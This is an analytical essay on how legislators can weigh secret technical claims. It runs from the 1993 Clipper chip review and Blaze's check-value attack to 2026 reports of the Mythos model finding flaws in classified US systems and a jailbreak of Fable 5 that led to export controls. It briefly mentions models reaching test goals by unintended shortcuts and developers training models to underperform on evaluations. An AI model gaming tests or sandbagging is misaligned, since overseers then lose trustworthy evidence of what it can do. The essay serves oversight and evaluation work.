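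The cleared members all agreed that people could reasonably conduct the main debate "on an unclassified basis". The secret briefings had covered, for example, the intelligence activities of particular countries, which an official needs to know when deciding how to treat one of them. But deciding what kind of encryption policy the United States should have required knowing only that some countries would always be friendly and others hostile. The committee published its report without a classified annex.

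The National Research Council admitted that its committee could not rule out that an agency had withheld something, but it gave two reasons for thinking that none had. Several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters for years and heard nothing that conflicted with their experience, and the agencies had every incentive to present their best case.

The second reason is only partly convincing in general, because an agency has as much incentive to hide secrets that embarrass it as to reveal secrets that support its policy. But it was sufficient for the claim the committee was testing. Officials had argued that some secrets would win over their critics, and they would have wanted the committee to hear those secrets.

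After learning the secrets, the members still took the agencies' concerns seriously. The National Research Council accepted that encryption would make it harder to catch criminals and gather intelligence. It recommended that the government relax its export controls gradually but keep some of them, partly to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. It also recommended that Congress and the executive branch develop encryption policy through public discussion.

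Carter had come to much the same view of secrecy in a different field twelve years earlier. But both were considering fairly general questions, such as whether physics favored the attacker or what kind of policy would suit a world full of computers. The surveillance programs raised narrower questions, such as how many FBI leads had proved useful or how many telephone numbers on the NSA's alert list met the legal standard. The answers were decisive, and they could be found only in secret files. Secret facts therefore probably matter more when officials are describing how a particular system has performed than when they are defending a general policy. A member who hears the standard reply can ask which fact would change a critic's mind, and then ask a cleared scientist to examine it. This works poorly for a decision due next week, since the committee took 18 months from its first meeting.

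### A chip with two purposes

The best-known proposal in the encryption debate was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on April 16, 1993. It was meant to give telephone users strong encryption while letting the police listen in with legal authorization. The NSA designed its encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Many people outside the government suspected that a secret algorithm might be weak or contain a hidden way in, so the government invited outside experts to examine it under clearance and report publicly, and five accepted.

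*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the Skipjack algorithm in the next 30 to 40 years. Part of the argument is that Skipjack used keys of 80 binary digits, or bits, while the standard commercial algorithm of the time used 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the 24 extra bits make the search about 17 million times longer. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for trying every Skipjack key to cost what trying every key of the older algorithm cost in 1993.

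A clever attacker might find a shortcut that avoids trying every key, and the five had to rely heavily on the NSA to assess that risk. They met for three days in June and three in July, and did some work separately in between. They ran statistical tests and examined the algorithm's structure, but wrote that a full evaluation would have taken many years of labor. They concentrated instead on checking how the NSA had done its evaluation, and were impressed by it. One of the five, David Maher, had a stake in the answer because he worked for AT&T and was helping to put the chip into one of its products at the time.

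The White House had asked the experts to assess only the algorithm. They realized that the security of a call depended on the whole system and began looking at the other parts too. But the government was still designing some of these, so they published their conclusions on the algorithm first and promised a final report on the rest.

| Part of the system | What the five had done by July 28, 1993 |
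|---|---|
| The Skipjack algorithm | Tested it, reviewed the NSA's evaluation and published their conclusions |
| The field that gives police access | Received a briefing from the NSA and postponed their assessment |
| The chip's resistance to tampering | Begun to investigate it and postponed their conclusions |
| The storage of the keys | Postponed their assessment because the design was unfinished |

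### Sixteen bits

The trouble was in the second part of the system. Each Clipper call used a new key. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained a copy of the call's key, locked with the individual chip's own key. Two agencies each held half of the chip's key. Police with a court order would record the field, read the chip's identification number from it, obtain the two halves and use them to unlock the call.

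The receiving chip was supposed to reject any call that came without a genuine field. But it did not have the sender's chip key, so it could not decrypt the field's encrypted part to check that it contained the right key. It relied instead on a check value, a short number in the field that had to match.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the 16-bit check value was too short. A field of random data had one chance in 65,536 of passing, so a computer that kept guessing had an even chance of finding one that worked within about 45,000 attempts. The receiving chip would then accept the call and encrypt it with the full strength of Skipjack, while police who recorded the field would get only nonsense.

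Blaze did not need to break Skipjack or even know how it worked. *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), a summary by an AT&T colleague who signed with his initials, reports that Blaze experimented with a prototype of a related device, a plug-in card called Tessera. AT&T argued that Clipper telephones would be harder to fool because calls happen in real time and users cannot easily get at the field.

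The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for the standard, was not much troubled and replied that "the government's basic design objective for key escrow technology was met", because users would get secure communications and the police could still carry out lawful wiretaps (NIST 1994). This was a reasonable description of how the chip would work when used as intended. The system was also voluntary, so a careful criminal could avoid it by using other encryption. But the police mainly wanted access to the calls of people with something to hide, and Blaze had shown that such people could use the government's own chip and still block wiretaps.

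The five reviewers had considered a threat of this kind. Brickell and colleagues gave as one reason for keeping the Skipjack algorithm secret that, if it became public, someone could build a device that worked with genuine Clipper chips but did not give the police access. Blaze got much the same result while the algorithm was still secret.

The 1993 review was not dishonest or careless. The five reviewers stated clearly what they had and had not examined, and Blaze's attack did not contradict their conclusions about Skipjack. The danger lies in how an official might use such a review. A member of Congress who heard in August 1993 that five independent experts had studied the secret chip and found it sound would have heard something close to the truth. To learn that the review was incomplete, the member would have had to ask which parts the experts had not yet assessed. Those parts included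 the access field, the main feature that distinguished Clipper from ordinary encryption.

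## What a senator was told about Mythos and classified systems in June 2026

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The model was Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, which restricts access to it because it is so good at finding software flaws.

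Warner, who is vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight, was passing on a claim about what Mythos could do, but he did not state the conditions of the test. Within two weeks, unnamed officials gave reporters a milder account, in which authorized testers used Mythos to look for weaknesses and found some. The NSA has not published the results, so nobody outside the government can say with confidence which account is more accurate.

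### How the remark traveled

Warner made the remark while arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release. He was already disputing this with the administration. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that made such testing voluntary, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order to him. The June 11 hearing was titled "AI and the American Dream", according to Huamani's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*, and was not about intelligence.

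The Economist quoted the remark on June 14, and it spread on social media about a week later. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that some users rephrased it as "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then warned against taking the quotation literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats.

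Joshi's word "surely" suggests that he was making an educated guess. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented the guess as fact, stating that the testers had paired Mythos with other defensive tools in a simulated environment. Like the original remark, the correction had gained new details as it was repeated.

Joshi later posted that an American official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the official said the work was part of a red-team exercise on internal networks, an authorized test in which people or software attack a system to find its weaknesses.

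On June 23 an official gave the Associated Press a similar account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran the tests together through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to Mythos so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters said in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* that it could not immediately verify the story. The New York Times separately reported the same day that the NSA had lost access to Mythos.

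| | Warner, citing Rudd | Unnamed officials | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | Broke in | Identified vulnerabilities | Whether it exploited any of them, and how long that took |
| How many systems | "Almost all" | Gave no number | How many systems the testers tried |
| How fast | In hours, not weeks | Some vulnerabilities within hours | How long the others took, and what would have taken weeks |
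| Where | Classified systems | Classified systems, in an authorized test of internal networks | Whether the systems were live or copies |

### How much the correction corrects

The officials' account is more cautious than Warner's and probably more accurate, but Joshi and the Associated Press may have spoken to the same person. Anyone speaking for the agencies would also have a reason to play down the result, because it is embarrassing to run classified systems that a commercial product can break into. Warner had the opposite incentive, since an alarming result helped his argument for mandatory tests.

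The official's statement to the Associated Press is also narrower than it may sound. The official said that Mythos found flaws within hours, and that this doesn't mean it could exploit them within hours. That leaves open the possibility that it exploited them the next day. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, rightly notes that the official did not say the model had exploited anything within hours, but the official does not seem to have said that it failed to, either.

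Anthropic has said that Mythos can find critical vulnerabilities and write exploits for them on its own. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, who had no wish to exaggerate the danger, signed a letter to the government describing the Mythos models as "quite good" at both tasks. Warner's version is therefore not absurd, but these general assessments don't show what Mythos did in this test.

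It is also possible that nobody misrepresented anything. A tester might say the model "got into" a system after it found a serious flaw, and a general or senator might repeat this as "broke into". The NSA's reviewers had a similar problem with the telephone records, when they unknowingly used the same terms to mean different things. If Rudd and Warner had agreed on one written sentence about the result, the public would at least know what Rudd had claimed.

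Warner repeated the claim in public, which the members briefed on warrantless surveillance could not do, and people who knew more than he did responded within two weeks. If he had misunderstood Rudd and kept the remark to himself, he might have gone on relying on it in closed meetings without anyone correcting him. But an exaggerated version also reached many people who never saw the correction, and foreign governments learned something about the state of American networks. The officials' own account confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems, so they apparently thought a partial disclosure was better than leaving Warner's version unanswered.

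### What the testers might have done

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. After finding a flaw, an attacker who wants to steal a secret usually has to reach the flawed machine, write an exploit that works on it, gain wider permissions and move to the machine that holds the secret. Any of these steps can fail. A flaw may be harmless because another defense keeps attackers from reaching it. AI models also sometimes report flaws that do not exist.

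Warner could have asked Rudd how many of these steps Mythos completed. Mythos might have only listed suspected flaws that nobody had yet confirmed, or it might have copied a marked file from a protected machine, which would be much stronger evidence. Testers often plant such a file so that everyone can agree on whether an attack succeeded.

He could also have asked whether Mythos started the test inside the classified networks. Agencies generally keep these networks separate from the internet, so an outside attacker first has to cross that gap, as Stuxnet's creators did with thumb drives. The official who spoke to Joshi described a test of internal networks, which suggests that the testers may have started Mythos inside. If so, the test would show what the model could do for a disloyal employee or a spy who had already got in. That is worth knowing, since both have happened, but it would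 not show that a remote attacker could use Mythos to read American secrets.

The testers may have attacked the working systems or copies of them. Testing a copy is safer, because an attack can crash a machine that people depend on. But a copy may lack recent patches and the security staff who watch the real network for intruders. A break-in on a live, monitored system would be much more worrying than the same break-in on a laboratory copy.

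The test would also have been easier for Mythos if the testers supplied the source code, the instructions that programmers write and outsiders often cannot see, because Mythos could then read the code for mistakes instead of probing the system from outside. This matters a great deal to someone estimating what a foreign attacker could do with the same model, but less to defenders, who have the code and want to find every flaw. An attacker may still be able to steal the code, however, and some classified systems presumably run commercial software that anyone can buy and study.

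Human help is harder to measure. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for particular operations. It is unclear whether any of them took part in this test. If Anthropic engineers guided the model, chose its tools and pointed it toward promising code, they deserve part of the credit for the result, and an attacker without such help would do worse. A legislator could ask what people did between the model's start and its success, and whether someone with ordinary training could have done the same.

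It is uncertain which version of Mythos the NSA tested. The agency already had access to Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's newer version, Mythos 5, appeared in June. Tom's Hardware dates the test to June 11, but that is the day Warner spoke. For the test to have happened that day, the testers would have had to run it and report to Rudd, and Rudd would have had to tell Warner, all before or during the hearing. The test more likely took place earlier, perhaps with the older version. Anyone using the result to decide how to treat Mythos 5 would need to know whether the NSA tested that version.

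### "Almost all" and "in hours"

International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* interprets "almost all of our classified systems" as nearly every system that Mythos was tested against. This reading is sensible, since the government has so many classified systems in so many agencies that the phrase can hardly mean nearly all of them. But the claim then depends on how the testers chose the systems. If they chose 20 that they already suspected of being weak, the result is little evidence about the rest.

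The number of attempts matters too. In an invented example, testers run Mythos 50 times against each of 20 systems, and each run has a 5 percent chance of getting in. The chance that all 50 runs fail on a given system is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent, so Mythos would get into about 18 of the 20 systems. Officials could accurately tell a senator either that Mythos broke into almost all of the systems or that about 95 percent of its attempts failed.

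The word "hours" has the same problem. If each run takes two hours, 50 runs take 100 hours one after another but only two hours if the testers run 50 copies of the model at once. Both figures are true, and a general would naturally repeat the shorter one. That would be honest, because it is the right figure for an attacker who can afford 50 copies. But a legislator who hears it learns how fast a well-funded attacker could work, not how quickly the model solves a problem.

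In a real attack, every attempt risks detection. If defenders had a 10 percent chance of spotting each of the 50 runs, they would almost certainly catch at least one. A model that succeeds only after many attempts might therefore do very well in a test without defenders and badly in a real attack, so a legislator can learn a lot by asking whether anyone was trying to stop the model during the test.

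### How to read a test score

Capability claims often include a number, which sounds more reliable than "almost all" but needs the same care. Suppose an official reports that a model completed a difficult simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to conclude with any confidence that the model succeeds 30 percent of the time.

Statisticians express the uncertainty as a range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 percent to about 65 percent, so the model might fail nearly always or succeed in most attempts. A model with a success rate at the bottom of that range would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5 percent of the time, and a model at the top would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5 percent of the time. If the testers had run 100 attempts and seen 30 successes, the interval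 would shrink to roughly 21 to 40 percent.

This interval accounts only for chance variation between attempts, not for the possibility that the simulated attack was easier than a real one or that the model could have done better with better tools. These errors can easily be larger, and running more attempts does not reduce them.

The score also depends on what the testers count as a success. An AI model in a test sometimes reaches the goal by a route that the testers did not intend, such as finding the answer in a file they forgot to protect. Suppose that in 40 attempts a model succeeds properly 12 times, takes such a shortcut 8 times and fails 20 times. The same test then supports three different scores:

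| How the testers treat the 8 shortcuts | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Leave them out | 12 of 32 | 37.5% |
| As successes | 20 of 40 | 50% |

None of these scores is simply wrong. A shortcut may show real skill at breaking into systems, or it may only show that the test was flawed. But an official can frighten a committee by citing the last row, or reassure it by citing the first, without saying anything false. A member who hears one score should ask what the others would have been.

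A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Warner's phrase "not in weeks" implies that somebody had an idea of how long the work would otherwise take, but it is unclear whether this came from a timed test of human experts, an earlier model or a general impression. The experts who wrote to the government in June said that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and exploiting them. The test revealed weaknesses in the networks either way, but it is evidence that Mythos is unusually capable only if a cheaper model or a good human team could not have found most of them. To find out, the testers would need to give another model and a human team the same systems, starting access and amount of time.

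### What a demonstration can prove

Officials or companies can also privately show members of Congress a model at work. A demonstration is more vivid than a number and may be the best way to get a busy legislator to take a new danger seriously. The broken centrifuge on the table in the White House Situation Room had the same appeal.

Like the centrifuge, a demonstration of an AI model proves only that something is possible. A member who watches a model break into a computer once knows that it can, if the computer and the model are what the presenters say they are. A member who sees one jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, knows that the safeguard doesn't always work.

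But one success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. Presenters rehearse and show what worked, and the audience cannot see the failures. If a model succeeds in only one attempt in ten, presenters who try 20 times beforehand have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one success to show. They might also have chosen a target with a flaw that they knew the model could find. This need not be dishonest, since presenters don't want to waste the committee's time.

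Demonstrations are even less useful for claims of safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in front of a committee might agree to a slightly different one an hour later, and a model that fails to break into a computer might succeed with better tools. To evaluate such claims, a member needs a record of many serious attempts to make the model misbehave, which no one can fit into a briefing.

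A committee could easily make a demonstration more informative by having a cleared engineer choose the targets, keep them secret from the presenters until the session starts, and agree beforehand on the number of attempts. A model with a 10 percent success rate would break into three new targets on the first try only once in a thousand sessions, so if the model did this, its success rate would be very unlikely to be that low. A model with a 50 percent success rate would do it once in eight sessions, so the committee still could not say that the model nearly always succeeds. The engineer should also include a target with no known flaw, to see whether the model reports one anyway, and should let an older model try the same targets.

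### Who can see the results

The red team that ran the test presumably has the most complete evidence, including records of what the model tried and what worked. Anthropic may have some of it, since it took part. The Senate intelligence committee oversees the NSA and has cleared staff, so Warner was in a much better position to ask for these records than Rockefeller was in 2003. It is not publicly known whether he has asked.

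Other government bodies have had uneven access to Mythos. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, was reportedly testing it in April. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, did not have the model then, according to Axios. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do, so the agency, much like a briefed legislator, was relying on a description from the people who knew the system best, although it had specialists who could have tested the model.

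Repeating the test became harder soon afterward. On June 12 the administration imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5, and parts of the NSA lost access to it. The official who spoke to Joshi said the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their permission had come through Project Glasswing. Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still have access to earlier versions. Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of such models, also lost the newest version, though International Business Times UK reports that allied governments kept access to Mythos Preview. An independent tester might therefore be able to repeat the test only if the NSA originally used the older model, and officials have not disclosed whether it did.

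The June 2 order, Executive Order 14409, could in principle provide better evidence about future models. It sets up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". He also disputed that the White House had scaled it back from earlier drafts.

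There is a reasonable case for a voluntary system, since companies may share more with testers they have chosen, and a month is a long delay in an industry that moves this fast. But a voluntary system leaves a gap in the evidence if the developer of a dangerous model declines to take part, and a month may be too short to find out what a new model can do with good tools. Legislators would need to know which developers had refused and how much of the month the testers had spent testing.

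Legislators also need to know what standard the government applies. On August 4, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security. Warner's office said basic questions remained about how the order would work in practice (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner is vice chairman of the intelligence committee, and if he had to ask for the standard, most other members had little chance of judging whether a particular model met it.

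Public test reports would help, but they may have become scarcer. International Business Times UK reported in June that the government had recently told the body that vets such models, presumably CAISI, to stop publishing its reports. This is a single news report and should carry less weight than an official document. If it is accurate, Congress and outside experts lost a source of the details that Warner's remark lacked.

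The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A report on flaws in a classified network would help anyone planning to attack it. Developers who knew the exact test questions could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score meant fewer restrictions. An attacker might also use a published threshold to work out which models are worth stealing.

These are reasons to hide the test questions and the flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide how many attempts the testers made, what tools and access they gave the model, what they counted as a success, or how human experts did on the same task. In 1993, the reviewers of the Skipjack algorithm published what they had and had not examined without revealing the algorithm. The NSA could do something similar for the Mythos test, or at least give the Senate committee one page with the number of systems and attempts,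 the access Mythos started with, and the number of break-ins that worked. An engineer could help check that page against the records, but Warner could read it on his own and see whether he had misunderstood Rudd.

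## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models as a claim of urgent threat

On June 12, 2026, the day after Senator Mark Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department did not publish the order and withdrew it 18 days later.

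Officials who call for immediate action against a threat are making four claims: that the danger is real, that it is near, that the action would reduce it, and that waiting would do more harm than acting. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. A legislator who thinks each claim is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 41 percent.

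The cost of waiting is the easiest figure to get wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials see a 10 percent chance that someone will use a model in a $10 billion attack within a month, and expect an order to prevent half of such attacks. If the risk is spread evenly over the month, waiting three days to check the evidence costs about $50 million, which is the expected damage the order would have prevented in that time. Officials are likely to cite the expected damage for the whole month instead, which is $1 billion. A legislator should compare the $50 million with the cost of shutting the model down for three days. Waiting could cost far more if an attacker is already at work, because most of the danger might then fall within those three days. Officials who want to act before anyone can check their evidence therefore need to show that the danger is imminent as well as large.

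### Ninety minutes

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing. On June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

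The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes someone on the government's side calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic said that the government called at about 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

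The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign person, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

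### Three different dangers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

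Anthropic understood the government's concern to be the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the government had given it only verbal evidence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further worry, that an organization linked to China might already have used Mythos. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access.

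Each of these dangers requires different evidence, and an order about foreigners suits them unequally.

| Danger | Evidence that would test it | Would barring foreign nationals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence may use the models | Intelligence on who is trying to get access, and tests of what the models would add to their abilities | Probably, against China and Russia, though Anthropic said it already blocked adversaries. The case for barring allies is much weaker. |
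| Users can get around Fable's safeguards | The prompts, the answers, and the same requests put to other models | Only in part, since an American could use the same prompts |
| Someone in China already has access to Mythos | Access logs and the name of the organization | Only if the organization got in as an ordinary customer |

In practice the order stopped the jailbreak completely, because Anthropic shut Fable down for Americans too. Nothing Lutnick wrote required this. Anthropic did it because it had difficulty checking nationality. The order also left every competing model available.

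The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of an intelligence risk a factual basis. But it found no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every country and every use. A member of Congress could reasonably have agreed with both points, accepting the first claim (that the danger is real) while doubting the third (that this action suits the danger).

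### What the jailbreak released

Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic argued on June 12 that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws.

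Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. The post also discloses that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact the company's first statement did not mention. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

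This is the right kind of comparison, because if anyone can get the same answer from a weaker model, taking Fable offline does not keep that answer from attackers. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but two outside specialists who read Amazon's research agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, saw some valid findings but "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* (2026).

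The flaws that weaker models also found were easy ones, so the comparison does not show what Fable would have done with the same prompts on harder targets. A tester could find out by using Amazon's technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class. It also says that thousands of hours of testing by the company, the American and British governments and private firms had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Those statements are reassuring, but a member would still want to know whether anyone tried these prompts on the harder problems.

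David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" anything but serious. He judged the jailbreak by the most dangerous thing the model could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the model produced. Anthropic argued in part that it had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. According to Anthropic, Amazon's prompts got the model to answer requests within this margin, but not the more dangerous requests beyond it. Sacks published no evidence that the prompts had gone further.

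The industry had no agreed way to settle such an argument. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. By the company's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Anthropic officials had also stressed to the administration, as a reason not to worry, that the technique was relatively simple, but simplicity would raise its score on the third.

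### Whether the threat was near

A 90-minute deadline implies that serious harm might occur that afternoon. But no official appears to have said publicly that anyone had used the technique in an attack. Anthropic had told the government several times about the release planned for June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the discussions, that the Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable without finding significant concerns. The main known change by June 12 was Amazon's report.

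Officials may have had a better reason for haste than they gave. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. Mythos had recently found weaknesses in classified systems. If these were still unrepaired in June, public access to a closely related model would have been more dangerous then than after the repairs. But this argument depends on whether the weaknesses had been repaired, which Amazon's report could not have shown. It would also have applied equally on June 9, when officials let the release go ahead.

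The harm from acting was fairly clear. Anthropic said it was recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Cybersecurity staff, including some at the NSA, also lost access to models they used to find and fix flaws. The harm from waiting is harder to estimate. In the administration's favor, it could reverse the order within weeks, as it did, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated finding instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. If that is true, it is relevant to the risk of waiting, since a flaw stays open longer when the company won't repair it, but it isn't evidence that the flaw was dangerous.

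### The new safeguard and the withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of American organizations, which he reserved the right to change at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters described in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

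Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. As with the Mythos test, this figure means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make. At exactly 99 percent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic adds that the few answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would matter more than the percentage blocked.

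The withdrawal does not show whether the new classifier removed a real danger or officials had concluded that the danger was small from the start. The phrase "now presented" seems to suggest the first, but an official who believed the second could equally have used it. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing center, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency looks weak. However, this is the company's paraphrase, and safeguards can be strong overall and still have one bad gap.

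The new classifier also addresses only one of the three worries. It can stop people from misusing Fable, but Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, including Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. He has not publicly explained why that risk had fallen by June 30. The promise to report malicious activity may be part of the explanation.

### Questions from Congress

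On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick. All four work on AI policy or represent the industry's home districts, and Obernolte is a video game developer. They relied on public accounts and conversations with experts. Bloomberg had published a copy of the order, but the government had not officially explained it, as Duncan reported that day.

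The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, several of which directly address parts of the urgency claim. The members asked for the factual basis of the intelligence risk, the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind it, and the names of the agencies and outside evaluators who prepared them. They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

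These are good questions, and Lutnick could probably have answered most of them without revealing secrets about a foreign government. The exception is the question about the factual basis of the intelligence risk, since the answer may well depend on such secrets. The question about other models was the most useful, because the answer would have tested Anthropic's main defense. The members asked for a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified roundtable. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

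At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licenses, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

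In their letter about the government's opaque standards, which MeriTalk dates to August 3, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models within 30 days, in "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". They noted that OpenAI had also limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration, and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without explanation. By then the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary framework for testing models, but had not said what was in it or who had seen it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported two days after the letter that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. It is also unclear whether the senators received an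 answer.

The format they asked for was sensible. A standard, such as how much a model must add to an attacker's abilities before the government steps in, can usually be public even if the test results cannot. Legislators who know the standard can then ask the narrower question of whether the secret results met it.

### The Iraqi drones

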